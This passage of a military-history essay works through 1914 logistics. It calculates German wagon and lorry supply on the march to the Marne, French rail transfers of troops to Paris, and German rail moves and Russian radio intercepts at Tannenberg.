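| Distance to railhead | Round trip | Load left after fodder | Delivered per day by 1,000 wagons | Wagons needed for 300 tons a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 2 days | 1.12 tons | 560 tons | about 540 |
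| 60 km | 4 days | 1.04 tons | 260 tons | about 1,150 |
| 100 km | 6.7 days | 0.93 tons | 140 tons | about 2,140 |

A round trip of 6.7 days agrees with Stahel's account, in which the right wing's horses made week-long journeys in early September. Deliveries at 100 kilometers are a quarter of those at 30 kilometers. Most of the loss comes from the time on the road, since even at 100 kilometers the horses eat only about a fifth of what they pull.

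A corps had about 2,550 vehicles of every kind, including guns, ambulances and field kitchens, so it could not send 2,140 of them to the railhead. If each of its 13 provision and vehicle columns had 62 wagons, as a heavy horse column did, the corps would have had about 800 wagons for food and fodder. With the railhead 100 kilometers away, those wagons would have delivered about 110 tons a day, a little over a third of what the corps needed. The army's own columns would have added to that.

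The assumptions are generous too. A heavy German column carried only about 0.9 tons per wagon, judging by the capacities given in *Trucks*, a page from the online history of the German army that also describes the mobilization trains. Petersen writes that planners normally expected wagons to cover 12 miles (about 20 kilometers) a day. At that pace, the round trip over 100 kilometers would take ten days. Even with the heavier load, a thousand wagons would deliver 80 tons a day, and a corps would need 3,750 of them.

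Generals had this problem long before railways. Davie's 2021 article describes a complaint by Prince Ferdinand of Brunswick in the Seven Years' War (1756–63). His army needed 600 wagonloads of supplies a day, carried 135 kilometers in four one-day stages. That took 2,400 wagons going forward and another 2,400 coming back, but all of Hesse could provide only 2,400.

In August 1914 the German troops were marching away from their supply wagons. A column covering 30 kilometers a day behind an army covering 22 gains only eight kilometers a day. If it starts 60 kilometers behind, it needs seven and a half days and 225 kilometers of road to catch up. A column that covers 20 a day never catches up. Davie describes the same limit in earlier wars, when supply convoys were only slightly faster than the troops and relied on the troops staying in camp for long periods. The First Army hardly stopped for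 three weeks, and Petersen writes that it lost contact with its transport in the first days of the campaign.

Road congestion made this worse, and Davie cites van Creveld's view that it was the main problem early in the campaign. A corps on the march occupied some 40 kilometers of road, and columns coming up from the railhead had to get past its tail while empty wagons came the other way.

### Horses without fodder

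Bringing fodder forward by wagon was practically impossible at these distances. The First Army had 84,000 horses, which by Petersen's figure ate nearly two million pounds a day, or about 900 tons, enough to fill one and a half trains. Under the table's assumptions, hauling that much 100 kilometers would have taken about 6,400 wagons and 26,000 horses, nearly a third of the army's total.

*No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, from the same online history, describes how the general staff considered fodder too difficult a problem and left it to lower-level commanders. The army had one horse for every three men in 1914, up from one for every four in 1870. The troops cut green grain from the fields, which made many horses sick. Some artillery horses reportedly died before they had crossed into Belgium.

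The cavalry suffered the worst shortages. A cavalry division was supposed to draw supplies from a nearby army corps once it had used up what it carried, but the divisions often moved from one army to another. No corps planned for them, so they had to beg supplies from whichever was closest. Petersen reports that one cavalry division had to leave the line because its horses were starving and exhausted, and that another cavalry unit halted two weeks into the offensive because it lacked supplies and ammunition. An army on the move relied on its cavalry to find the enemy, so the lack of oats may have left the Germans with less information as well as less fighting power.

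The men did much better, because northern France and Belgium were rich farming country in the middle of the harvest. Egor Kankrin, a Russian supply officer in the Napoleonic Wars, reckoned that a corps of 30,000 could live for a day or two off a district with more than 35 inhabitants per square kilometer. Belgium had 220 in 1900 and France 86. Davie points out that this rule suits a force with about one horse to every seven men, far from the ratio in 1914. The rule also holds only if the corps keeps moving into fresh country, and troops in the second line had to follow through villages that the first had already emptied.

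Living off the land greatly helped the right wing get as far as it did. A corps that found its fodder locally needed about 140 tons of supplies a day instead of 300, and a thousand wagons could deliver just that much over 100 kilometers. Any food the corps also found locally left more room in the wagons for shells. But the system worked only while the army kept moving. A corps that stopped to fight for several days used up the food and fodder nearby while its guns were firing more than ever.

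### What the lorries added

Motor transport was the army's main answer to the gap. The staff had expected the Belgians and French to wreck their railways, and *Trucks* describes how the army built the standard motor column to supply troops far from a working railhead. The column had 17 trucks, each carrying four tons and pulling a trailer with two more, for a total of 102 tons. It traveled at about 30 kilometers an hour and could go 100 kilometers before refueling. A column that made a 200-kilometer round trip every day, about seven hours of driving, delivered as much as about 730 horse wagons. Three columns could supply a corps from a railhead 100 kilometers away, and they could easily catch up with marching troops.

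Germany had too few trucks. It had 9,639 registered in 1914, but the army requisitioned only about 2,000 to avoid crippling the economy. Few matched the standard army model, which the government had subsidized private owners to buy. At three motor columns each, the 34 corps in the west would have needed more than 1,700 trucks making the full trip every day without a breakdown, but some of the army's trucks went to other fronts or to the cavalry. Light columns carried only 45 tons.

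Petersen describes truck drivers working around the clock, with few spare parts and frequent accidents. The convoys had no radio, so staff officers had to drive out and look for them when plans changed. By 9 September nearly 60 percent of the motor vehicles had broken down. Ammunition took precedence over gasoline, so drivers sometimes could not find fuel for the trucks that were supposed to haul the shells.

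If the 60 percent figure is right, the trucks were failing just as the distance made them most necessary. A motor column that shrinks from 17 trucks to seven loses about 60 tons a day. Replacing that at 100 kilometers would have taken more than 400 horse wagons, which the Germans did not have. The loss of trucks probably did more harm than the horses' slow pace, which the planners could predict.

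### Whether supply decided the Marne

Historians agree that the German right wing was badly supplied by early September, but they disagree about what difference it made to the battle. Stahel (2009) argues that before the Marne the armies had already passed what Clausewitz called the culminating point, beyond which an attacker is too weak to gain by continuing. He says that exhausted, underfed horses could not haul enough supplies over 100 kilometers, and that the right wing ran disastrously short of ammunition. He adds that German officers never properly criticized the campaign's planning and supply, and that their successors made the same mistake on a larger scale when they invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

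Petersen thinks the plan was doomed from the start because it gave the armies no workable means of supply and so deprived them of the speed it depended on. Poor supply did wear out horses and men, but the marching record shows little sign that it slowed the infantry before 5 September. The First Army slowed only as it neared the Marne, which Davie attributes to the scale of the fighting. He estimates that the German armies were about five days ahead of Schlieffen's schedule, though some 150 kilometers too far east.

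In *Supplying War*, Van Creveld did not blame supply for the German defeat at the Marne, but he thought that even if the Germans had won, their advance would probably have petered out soon afterward, because the railheads could not keep up, the horses lacked fodder and the troops were exhausted.

The participants' account comes chiefly from Hermann von Kuhl, chief of staff of the First Army. According to 1914-1918-online's *Kuhl, Hermann Joseph von*, he argued after the war that the Germans could have overcome the crisis on the Marne by attacking, and that an order, discussed in the next section, spoiled the chance. He therefore cannot have thought that his army was out of shells. He was also well informed about supply. He and Bergmann, another retired general, wrote *Movements and supply of the German First Army during August and September* (1929), a study of more than 230 pages published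 by the U.S. Army's staff school at Fort Leavenworth.

But Kuhl was defending the army whose staff he had run. Petersen counts him among the former officers who held that Schlieffen had left a nearly perfect plan and that Moltke ruined it. Groener, who had been responsible for the railways, belonged to the same group. Both had good reason to prefer an explanation that blamed their dead chief, which fits Stahel's complaint that the German literature passed over supply. Kuhl's confidence in a successful attack is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, Kuhl was there, while Stahel was working from documents nearly a century later.

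The underlying disagreement between Stahel and van Creveld is about how many shells the batteries had on about 8 September. The wagon calculations cannot settle this, because an army uses the stock it carries as well as what arrives each day. Davie's article reports a 1960 calculation by John Moore that compared two ways of using the 4,105 wagons of an American Civil War army. If the wagons shuttled to and from a depot, they could support the army 160 kilometers away. If they marched with it as a rolling store, the army could go 280 kilometers in about two weeks, but it then had to find a new source of supply or face ruin.

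A German corps had 34 ammunition columns and could fight a battle of several days from its own wagons, even with very little coming up from behind. By 5 September, however, the First Army had marched 430 kilometers in 20 days, far beyond Moore's limit. It had found much of its food along the way, but it had fought at Mons and Le Cateau, and its columns were probably no longer full.

The halt on the Marne also let the wagon columns catch up with the army. At 30 kilometers a day, a load that left a railhead 100 kilometers away on 5 September would have arrived on the 8th. Any shortage of shells during the battle was therefore more likely to affect particular batteries than the whole right wing. Stahel could still be right, since a shortage at a few important places can be enough to lose a battle. But the stronger claim, that supply had decided the outcome before the fighting began, would need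 evidence from ammunition returns that guns stopped firing.

Van Creveld's claim about a further advance is easier to check. If the Germans had won and marched on for another week at their old pace, while the railhead kept advancing 15 or 16 kilometers a day, the gap would have grown to about 150 kilometers. A horse wagon would have needed ten days for the round trip, so a thousand wagons would have delivered 80 tons a day, about a quarter of a corps's needs. Fewer than half the motor vehicles were still running. The capture of Maubeuge might have let the engineers open the direct line and shorten the distance, but only after they had repaired whatever the garrison had destroyed. The French, meanwhile, were falling back toward their own stations, where the trains still ran.

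## How French trains shifted the balance at the Marne

By 24 August 1914 Joffre's attacks in Lorraine and the Ardennes had failed, and three German armies were coming around his left through Belgium. The Past's *Miracle on the Marne* puts French casualties in that month's battles at about 260,000. Plan XVII had sent most of his troops east, leaving too few in the northwest. Over the next two weeks he moved part of the eastern force across France by train, behind his retreating front. On 5 September some of those troops ran into the German flank outside Paris.

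### A new army on the left

On 25 August, Joffre ordered his left and center to fall back to the Somme and the Aisne while a new force assembled around Amiens, beyond the British, to strike the Germans in the flank as they followed. He wanted VII Corps, four reserve divisions and perhaps another active corps in place by 2 September. General Michel-Joseph Maunoury took command on 26 August, and the force became the Sixth Army.

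VII Corps had the longest way to go. It had begun the war with the First Army, advancing from the Belfort Gap toward Mulhouse in Alsace (Herwig, *The Marne, 1914*, 2009). By Lepage's figures, a French corps of two divisions needed at least 60 trains. On one line carrying 48 trains a day, the journey of about 550 kilometers by way of Paris should have taken two and a half days, compared with more than three weeks on foot. On 29 August, four days after the order, part of the corps was fighting at Proyart, east of Amiens.

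The German First Army, under General Alexander von Kluck, reached Cantigny, south of Amiens, on 30 August, three days before Maunoury's assembly was due to end. Joffre had picked an unloading area that the Germans could reach on foot before the last trains arrived. Reserves moved by rail need safe stations to unload at, and the Sixth Army no longer had them on the Somme. It fell back toward Paris. According to *Military Operations*, the British official history, it withdrew without serious interference, and on 2 September it held a line north of the city from Senlis through Creil to Mouy.

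The second big transfer was IV Corps, which came from the Third Army near Verdun. The usual account is that it left in 109 trains starting on 2 September and assembled near Paris by 6 September. The number of trains looks high for a corps of two divisions and may include supply trains or other units. The dates are more believable. At 48 trains a day, 109 trains would take 2.3 days to pass a given point, and loading, unloading and a roundabout journey of some 350 kilometers would add most of another day, so the last train would have unloaded on 5 September. Herwig puts the corps in place by 7 September, which leaves a day or two for delays not included in this calculation. On foot, the corps would have arrived around 13 September, after the battle.

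| Unit | From | To | Dates | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VII Corps | First Army, Alsace | Amiens, then north of Paris | From 25 August; in action 29 August | 60 or more (estimate) |
| 55th and 56th Reserve Divisions | Lorraine, east of Verdun | South of Amiens, then north of Paris | Last days of August | 60 or more (estimate) |
| 61st and 62nd Reserve Divisions | Northern France | Paris | By 7 September | 60 or more (estimate) |
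| 45th Division | Algeria, by ship and train | Paris | By 7 September | 30 or more (estimate) |
| IV Corps | Third Army, near Verdun | Paris | 2 to 6 or 7 September | 109 (reported, unconfirmed) |
| British 6th Division | Saint-Nazaire, on the Atlantic | South of Paris | Ordered 9 September | Up to 20 a day on two lines |

The Sixth Army's moves come to only about 320 trains. This estimate assumes 30 trains a division, the bottom of Lepage's range, though some of the units probably marched part of the way. The concentration in early August had taken 5,278 trains, so Joffre had plenty of capacity. His difficulties were finding trains in the right place, writing timetables during a retreat, and choosing stations that would still be in French hands when the troops arrived.

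The move in the last row started too late. *Dans les embarras de Rouen* (Lepage, 2014) describes how the staff split the British 6th Division between two routes, with ten trains a day on each, and chose the stations where the horses would drink and the men would eat. Joffre's instruction for the move is dated 9 September, the day the Germans began to retreat.

### The taxis

The most famous troop movement of the battle was by road. General Joseph Galliéni, the military governor of Paris, had the city's taxis gather on the esplanade of the Invalides on 6 September, and they left for Nanteuil-le-Haudouin the next day, according to Theatrum Belli's *Reconstitution des célèbres Taxis de la Marne* (2014). Ladoues writes in *'Miracle' of the Marne*, an article for the news agency AFP, that about 700 taxis carried 5,000 to 6,000 soldiers but played only a small role in the victory.

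The taxis carried 3 to 4 percent of the Sixth Army, which had about 150,000 men. Five or six trains could have carried as many infantry. The passengers belonged to IV Corps, so most of them had reached Paris by rail a day or so earlier. The taxis took them the last stretch, without guns or horses. Porte calls the episode famous but in many ways anecdotal.

Using cars still made sense. Nanteuil is about 50 kilometers from Paris, too short a distance for a whole corps to gain anything by boarding trains again. The troops could march for two days or drive for one night, and Galliéni could find enough vehicles for a single brigade, though he could not have brought a corps from Verdun that way.

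### What made the transfers possible

Most of the French network was still working. Joffre had lost the main lateral lines of the north in the retreat, and the remaining ones ran far behind the front, so his trains made long detours. But the enemy had not touched those lines, and at 30 kilometers an hour a detour of 100 kilometers added a little over three hours.

The main lines converged on Paris, which had been a handicap before the war but now helped the French. Once the fighting came to the city, troops from almost anywhere in France could reach the battlefield on a main line. The stations were crowded with civilians, however. Herwig writes that at noon one day early in September, ten thousand people were waiting at the Montparnasse station for trains to the west, and enough had booked at the Invalides station to fill its trains for a week. The civilians were mostly leaving by the southern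 and western stations, which must have helped keep them out of the way of troops coming from the east.

Joffre also controlled the railways, because French law put the commander in chief in charge of the lines in the zone of the armies. His headquarters included a railway directorate. In August the zone had covered mainly the Est network, but it expanded as the armies fell back. Lepage traces its new rear boundary from Le Havre through Le Mans, Tours and Nevers to Belfort. One headquarters could now route a corps from the Swiss border to the Channel, and Lepage judges that Joffre used the railways well.

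The prewar system also allowed changes at short notice. Each main military line ended at a regulating station, where a railwayman and an officer together sent trains on to particular unloading stations. Until then, even the officer in charge of a train did not know its destination. The schedule was rigid up to the regulating station, but the staff could improvise beyond it, which probably helped when the Sixth Army's assembly area had to move from the Somme to Paris. French troop trains were also all alike, with 50 cars each, so any train could take any unit. The British army had come up from its ports in 340 trains of five types, which were not interchangeable.

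British officers did not always accept French control. Lepage cites a captain's report that a British major drew his revolver to make a signalman hold back a train of wounded men, and hit the man with a stick to hurry him. The regulating officer at Villeneuve-Saint-Georges reported similar incidents elsewhere and asked that the French keep control of their own railways. These quarrels caused delays but do not seem to have stopped any of the large moves.

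Joffre could take troops from the east only if those who stayed could hold the line. They had the fortresses of Verdun, Toul, Épinal and Belfort, and General Noël de Castelnau's Second Army held the Grand Couronné, the heights around Nancy. Between 24 and 28 August, his army had stopped a German drive toward the Moselle. Most of the transfers took place in the lull that followed, which lasted until the night of 3 September, when the Germans attacked again on both sides of Nancy.

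The defense nearly gave way. Castelnau had already given up several divisions to the Third Army, and on 5 September he telegraphed that he would rather abandon Nancy than wear out his troops. Joffre told him to hold on if at all possible. Two days later a reserve division abandoned a height north of the city, and Castelnau, who had just learned of a son's death, prepared to withdraw. His own staff contacted Joffre, who ordered him to stay another 24 hours. The Germans had not noticed that the height was empty, and the French reoccupied it. On 8 September the German attacks weakened as the younger Moltke began moving troops west. A French collapse at Nancy would have let the Germans into the rear of the armies on the Marne, so Joffre's transfers were a gamble that the eastern front would hold for about two weeks.

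### Divisions on the western wing

The German right wing, made up of the First, Second and Third Armies, started the campaign with 16 corps, or 32 divisions. By 6 September it had about 24 divisions, because one corps was watching Antwerp, another was besieging Maubeuge, and Moltke had sent two more to East Prussia. By one count, the Allied divisions facing the right wing rose from 17.5 on 23 August to 41 on 6 September. The Germans had therefore gone from almost two divisions for each Allied one to about three for every five.

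Trains account for a good part of this reversal but not most of it. The Allies gained 23.5 divisions, and the Sixth Army's nine in the table are fewer than half of those. The British added one. The Musée du Génie, the museum of the French army's engineers, counts four British infantry divisions in early August, and a fifth had joined them by the end of the month. Many of the rest belonged to General Ferdinand Foch's new Ninth Army, which Joffre formed largely from Fourth Army troops who had been fighting the German center in the Ardennes. As both sides swung south, these troops came opposite the German right, and most of them got there on foot. Porte adds that trains also reinforced the Allied center, so the railways' share was somewhat larger than nine divisions.

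The Germans' own loss of strength also mattered. With the four missing corps, the right wing would have had 32 divisions against 41. General Dupont, who ran French military intelligence in 1914, thought the two corps sent east were "perhaps our salvation". In *Le haut commandement allemand en 1914*, he asks readers to imagine one of them between the First and Second Armies on 7 September, where there were hardly any German troops.

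### Why the German left wing could not help

The Germans had troops to spare farther south. Schlieffen had wanted only four corps in Lorraine and Alsace, Dupont writes, and two of those were to move to the far right as soon as possible if the French did not attack. Moltke put eight there because he expected a French offensive. Kluck had begun the campaign assuming that reinforcements would come from the left wing. By late August he needed them, Tuchman writes in *The Guns of August* (1962), to make up for his casualties, the corps at Antwerp, a brigade in Brussels and the units guarding his lengthening supply route.

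In the *French Review of the War*, his official account of the campaign, Joffre later claimed some of the credit for keeping the eight corps in the south, presenting the attacks in Alsace and Lorraine as meant to hold German forces away from the north. He was defending a plan that had failed, and the troops he sent into Lorraine were certainly trying to win there. The attacks may have helped to pin the Germans down, but Moltke had decided before the war where to put the eight corps.

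The main obstacle was time. Suppose Moltke had ordered an active corps in Lorraine to join the right wing. Its 140 trains would have traveled about 800 kilometers, back into Germany, north along the Rhine to Aachen, and then through Liège and Belgium. If the Belgian lines had carried 40 of these trains a day, the rail journey would have taken about five days. The corps would then have had to march for another five or six days from a railhead 100 to 130 kilometers behind the fighting. To reach the Marne by 6 September, it would have had to leave Lorraine by about 27 August. Even 40 trains a day is a generous assumption, since it would have matched all the traffic going from Weywertz toward the right wing in early September. A second corps on the same route would have arrived more than three days after the first.

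In late August Moltke saw little need for such a move, because his armies were winning almost everywhere and the Sixth Army in Lorraine, under Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, was attacking toward the Moselle. By 5 September he had changed his mind and tried to take troops from Rupprecht for a new army on the Oise, northeast of Paris. Rupprecht and his chief of staff objected. The Kaiser, who had come to their headquarters to see Nancy fall, took their side, and the troops stayed. Herwig puts the Sixth Army's casualties in September at almost 29,000, most of them in the fighting for the Grand Couronné.

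Obeying the order to move troops from Lorraine would not have saved the battle for the Germans. A corps that left on 5 September could not have reached Kluck's army before about the 15th, and the German retreat began on the 9th. The XV Corps did make the journey, and it joined the line on the Aisne in mid-September.

Some French troops had farther to go than the Germans, most of all those moving from Alsace to Amiens, but trains carried them almost to the battlefield. IV Corps took four or five days to get from Verdun to Paris. The Germans had interior lines only as far as their own frontier. Beyond it they were on exterior lines, mostly because their troops had to walk the last part of the journey.

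### Whether the trains won the battle

French trains put an army beside Paris. It helps to follow the battle and identify what else had to happen at each point to see how much the trains explain the outcome.

On 2 September Moltke ordered the First Army to follow behind the Second and guard its flank against Paris. But Kluck was chasing the French Fifth Army and believed the Allies were beaten, so he crossed the Marne east of the city on the 3rd, ahead of the Second Army. Personal dislike may have contributed. According to Mental Floss, Kluck thought General Karl von Bülow of the Second Army was a washed-up old man, and Bülow thought Kluck was selfish and unreliable. French railways played no part in Kluck's mistake. If he had obeyed Moltke, the French Sixth Army would have met a German army facing it, or at least one close enough to turn in time.

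Airmen and cavalry patrols saw the German columns turn southeast past Paris, and by 3 September Galliéni knew that their flank was open. He pushed Maunoury eastward. On the 4th, General Louis Franchet d'Espèrey, the Fifth Army's new commander, worked out a similar plan with a British staff officer, and Joffre ordered a general attack for the 6th. French writers have long argued over whether Galliéni or Joffre deserves the credit. Herwig writes that the two men arrived at the same plan, and the dispute hardly matters for the question of the trains, because either man needed troops near Paris to carry the plan out. Galliéni had asked for a mobile force as well as a garrison, and Joffre's transfers gave him that force. Good reconnaissance determined when the French attacked. Even with the Sixth Army in place, they would probably have attacked later without reports from the air, perhaps after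 Kluck had noticed the danger.

Joffre also needed the British, whose commander, Sir John French, had considered withdrawing to the Channel ports. On 5 September Joffre visited him and appealed to the honor of England. If he had failed, the most dangerous part of the German line would have faced fewer attackers.

The fighting began near the river Ourcq that same day, a day early, when part of Maunoury's Sixth Army met the German IV Reserve Corps, about 24,000 men under General Hans von Gronau. Although heavily outnumbered, Gronau attacked and held the French for 24 hours. Kluck then brought back one corps after another to face Maunoury, and by 7 September the Sixth Army was in serious trouble. It never broke through. The first rail transfers had made its attack possible, and without the last one, the French IV Corps, it might well have lost.

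Kluck's reply opened the gap that most accounts treat as decisive. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, he and Bülow each gave orders to the same two corps without telling the other. Kluck's order prevailed and the corps marched to the Ourcq, leaving about 30 miles (50 kilometers) of front with almost no infantry. The British and the left of the French Fifth Army advanced into the gap.

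The gap between Kluck's and Bülow's armies depended on the railways, though it is often treated as a rival explanation. Kluck pulled the two corps west because Maunoury was attacking his flank, and Maunoury was there because of the trains. The railways do not explain why Kluck and Bülow failed to coordinate, or why Moltke, who stayed in Luxembourg, did nothing to make them. A better-run German army could have shortened its line and stayed in contact, but it would have had to stop advancing, and that alone would have ended the attempt to win in six weeks.

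On 6 September, between Paris and Verdun, about 1,080,000 French and British soldiers with 3,000 guns faced 750,000 Germans with 3,300. Even without the Sixth Army's 150,000 men, the Allies would have had 930,000, almost a quarter more than the Germans. They needed the transfers to put those 150,000 men at one end of the front, where Kluck had to turn around to meet them.

Exhaustion is a weaker explanation, since both sides suffered from it. Kluck's First Army had lost about 20,000 men killed, wounded or sick, and had marched farther than almost any other. But the French Fifth Army and the British had retreated about as far, and IV Corps had been defeated in the Ardennes, though the men who came by train had at least been spared marching during those days. Tiredness and poor supply probably made the Germans less able to recover from the crisis, but the First Army was still pushing Maunoury's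 men back on 8 and 9 September.

That success is why so many German officers blamed Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch. On 8 September Moltke sent him by car to visit the armies, with instructions that nobody wrote down. He found Bülow thinking of retreat. On the 9th he reached the First Army, told Kuhl about the gap and ordered the army back on Moltke's authority. Kuhl later blamed this order for the lost chance of victory. Bülow's deputy adjutant, quoted by Herwig, went further in 1965. He thought that if Hentsch's car had hit a tree, Germany would have had a ceasefire within two weeks. Herwig reports that the General Staff's files on the mission are almost empty, so we can no longer establish exactly what Moltke told Hentsch to do.

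Kuhl may have been right that his army could beat Maunoury, but it is much less likely that it could have stayed where it was. Bülow was also pulling back on the 9th, and the British were crossing the Marne behind Kluck's left. Even if the First Army had driven the French toward Paris, it would have had an enemy force in its rear, between it and its wagon columns, which already stretched over more than 100 kilometers. Hentsch probably brought the retreat forward by a day or so, and may have saved the First Army from a worse outcome.

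It therefore seems that the battle could not have happened as it did without the transfers. Without VII Corps and the reserve divisions, Galliéni would have had little more than a garrison to send against Kluck's flank, and Kluck would have had no reason to strip the front beside Bülow. The French might still have stopped the Germans farther south, given their numbers and German supply problems that worsened each day. But the trains did not cause Kluck to expose his flank, and they were not how Joffre learned of it.

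The trains gave the French no lasting advantage. The Germans retreated about 65 kilometers to the Aisne, where the shorter haul from the railheads let each wagon deliver about twice as much a day. The fall of Maubeuge had freed its besiegers to march south, and the German corps from Lorraine was arriving by rail. The Allies were now marching away from their railheads, across rivers whose bridges were down, and by mid-September they could advance no farther.

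## Moving reserves by rail in East Prussia and the race to the sea

We cannot tell from the Marne alone whether railways favored defenders in general or just helped France in September 1914. Two other campaigns that year give a broader test. In East Prussia the Germans defended, using trains against a Russian army that had walked in from distant stations. In the race to the sea, which followed the Marne, both sides sent corps north by rail to attack.

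### The defense of East Prussia

East Prussia, Germany's easternmost province, lay between the Baltic and Russian Poland. The German Eighth Army, of at most 200,000 men, had to hold it while the rest of the army tried to beat France. An invader would have to split its forces around the Masurian Lakes, a chain about 50 miles (80 km) long with only narrow passages between them. *Tannenberg* (Jackson, 2002) describes staff exercises of 1891, 1898 and 1899 in which Schlieffen worked out how a smaller army could exploit this split. It should attack whichever Russian army came within reach first with its full strength, then attack the other. The plan would work only if the Germans could move from one Russian army to the other faster than the two could join up.

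The Russian First Army, under General Paul von Rennenkampf, crossed East Prussia's eastern frontier on 17 August 1914. The Second Army, under General Alexander Samsonov, crossed the southern one a few days later. On 20 August the German Eighth Army attacked Rennenkampf at Gumbinnen and lost. Its commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, spoke of retreating 150 miles to the far side of the Vistula. The younger Moltke called Paul von Hindenburg out of retirement to replace him and made Erich Ludendorff chief of staff. When they reached the army's headquarters at Marienburg on 23 August, its staff had already ordered most of the movements that led to the Battle of Tannenberg.

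The staff left a cavalry division and some garrison troops in front of Rennenkampf and sent nearly everything else against Samsonov.

| German corps | How it moved | Position against Samsonov | In action |
|---|---|---|---|
| I Corps | By rail from the Gumbinnen front, through Marienburg | Western flank | In part on 26 August, complete on 27 August |
| XX Corps | Already in the south | Center | From 23 August |
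| XVII Corps | On foot from the Gumbinnen front | Eastern flank | 26 August |
| I Reserve Corps | On foot from the Gumbinnen front | Eastern flank | 26 August |

### I Corps by train, the others on foot

General Hermann von François's I Corps was the closest to the railway and had the farthest to go. EBSCO's *Battle of Tannenberg (1914)* gives the journey as 200 miles (320 km), while other accounts give only a minimum of more than 150 kilometers. The longer figure fits the roundabout line through Marienburg better, since even the straight-line distance is nearly 200 kilometers.

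A train ran every 30 minutes, day and night, and the troops unloaded each one in 25 minutes instead of the usual hour or two. They could therefore clear each train before the next arrived using a single ramp. At the usual speed they would have needed two to four, which small country stations seldom had.

The formula for reinforcement time predicts the corps's arrival quite well. At 48 trains a day, 140 trains take 70 hours to pass. With 11 hours for the journey and four or five for loading and unloading, the total is about 85 hours, or three and a half days. Hear Myself Talk History's *Sunday, August 23*, a day-by-day narrative of the war, reports that the corps began boarding at one in the afternoon on 23 August, so all of it should have arrived by early on the 27th. It also reports that floods delayed the empty trains from Danzig. If some trains had already left on the 22nd, as other accounts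 suggest, the shortage of cars probably delayed the corps by about a day.

On 25 August Ludendorff ordered François to attack the next day, and François objected that much of his artillery was still on the railway. He gained little on the 26th. On the 27th he had all his guns and bombarded the Russian I Corps at Usdau so heavily that it left its trenches before the German infantry attacked. Marching some 200 kilometers by road, his corps would have needed nine days and arrived on about 1 September, after the battle.

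For XVII Corps and I Reserve Corps, marching made more sense. On 23 August they were about three days' march from Samsonov's flank, and a corps gains nothing by rail below roughly that distance. They would also have had to wait for I Corps to clear the line, and their own 225 trains would then have taken almost five days to pass. They were tired from Gumbinnen, so Ludendorff gave them a day's rest. On the 25th he ordered them to hurry to Bischofsburg, and Hear Myself Talk History's *Tuesday, August 25* describes a march of more than 34 miles (55 km) in great heat. The next day they defeated the Russian VI Corps, which Samsonov had sent about 20 miles away from the rest of his army.

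### The Russian approach

Samsonov's men had walked much farther. Kearsey (1932), in *A Study of the Strategy and Tactics of the East Prussian Campaign*, puts their march from the unloading stations at 115 miles (185 km) in seven days. They averaged about 26 kilometers a day, much of it over sandy tracks, which was faster than the German First Army marched through Belgium. By 24 August the army was spread over 60 miles, with gaps between its columns, and many men had fallen behind or were sick.

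Russian track was wider than German track, so Russian trains stopped at the frontier. Beyond it, the Russians could use the Prussian railways only with captured locomotives and cars. Everything else went forward by horse wagon. Jackson writes that the Russians had deliberately neglected a 75-mile strip along their side of the border to hinder a German invasion, and their own wagons now had to cross it. A wagon sent back 185 kilometers to the original stations would have needed 12 days for the round trip, though some corps could draw on a station closer to the frontier.

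The army had also started too early. France had begged Russia to attack quickly to take pressure off the west. According to Jackson, the troops had more or less assembled by 13 August, but their supply services were not ready until 19 August. Kearsey thinks the Russian I Corps gave way at Usdau partly because the men were hungry.

The Russians also could not easily move troops between their two armies. Kearsey says they had no railways along the frontier, but he also says the main line from Petrograd (St. Petersburg until that year) to Warsaw ran parallel to East Prussia for 80 miles. That line was about 50 miles back from the frontier, so a corps using it would have had to march three or four days at each end.

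Rennenkampf's army could have helped Samsonov by marching southwest, but after Gumbinnen it halted to resupply and did not move again until 23 August, by which time it had lost contact with the Germans. Kibak (2020), in *The Battle of Tannenberg*, thinks a severe lack of supplies was the main reason it failed to help, while Kearsey blames Rennenkampf's judgment. Max Hoffmann, the Eighth Army's operations officer, liked to say that the two Russian generals had quarreled during the war with Japan and would never help each other. Jackson doubts the quarrel happened, because Samsonov was in the hospital with a wound on the supposed date.

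Rennenkampf's halt, whatever its cause, mattered as much as the trains. On 26 August his southern wing was due at Gerdauen, about 60 kilometers from Bischofsburg. If he had followed the Germans closely from the 21st, XVII Corps and I Reserve Corps could hardly have turned away from him. The railway let the Germans exploit a slow enemy, but it would have been much less useful against one who stayed close.

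### What the radio messages added

The Germans took a large risk in leaving so few troops in front of Rennenkampf, but they knew from Russian radio messages that it was smaller than it looked. The Russians had too little cable for telephone lines between headquarters, and too few copies of their new codebook. Samsonov had no copy and sent orders uncoded.

ASA Review's *The War in the Ether* (1952), which the U.S. Army's code-breaking agency translated from German material, calls Tannenberg the first battle in which intercepted radio was decisive. It describes two long uncoded messages that reached Hindenburg on 25 August. One contained Rennenkampf's orders to his southern corps and showed that his army would not reach the Gerdauen line until the 26th. The other, from Samsonov, showed where each of his corps was going. That evening Hindenburg issued orders for the attack.

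These dates count against the stronger claims about the radio intercepts. François's corps was already boarding trains on the 23rd, and by ASA Review's own account the German plan was essentially complete that evening. By then, a shorter intercept and an order found on a dead Russian officer had helped persuade Hindenburg that he could move XVII Corps south. The long messages confirmed a plan already under way.

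Intercepts did not guarantee good decisions, either. Before Gumbinnen the Germans had learned by radio that Rennenkampf's troops would be resting on 20 August, and they attacked that day and lost. On the 26th they concluded from another message that one of his corps was marching to help Samsonov. The Eighth Army allowed for this when it rewrote its orders the next evening, but the corps never arrived.

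Participants disagreed about how much the intercepted messages mattered, and most had reputations to protect. According to the German official history, the messages had no influence, which is hard to believe. Hoffmann admitted that "we knew the enemy's plans", but he also thought Hindenburg had received too much credit. The historian Zimmermann warns that the German version of the battle came largely from its former commanders. The dates suggest that Hindenburg would probably have fought Samsonov without the intercepts, but he might have kept more troops back to watch Rennenkampf.

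Kearsey gives the Germans a superiority of only 23 battalions at Tannenberg, roughly the infantry of one corps. Without I Corps they would have had no advantage in numbers. But the trains do not explain why the defeat was so complete. Samsonov kept pushing his center forward while both his flanks collapsed. On 28 August François disobeyed an order to turn northeast and marched east instead, spreading detachments across the Russians' line of retreat. Three of Samsonov's five corps were destroyed, and he shot himself. Estimates of Russian losses range from under 80,000 men to about 140,000.

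### The two corps that came too late

In late August Moltke sent two corps, the Guard Reserve Corps and XI Corps, from his right wing in Belgium to East Prussia. They had been besieging Namur, which had just fallen. Ludendorff later wrote that he had told headquarters he did not need them and that they would come too late for the battle.

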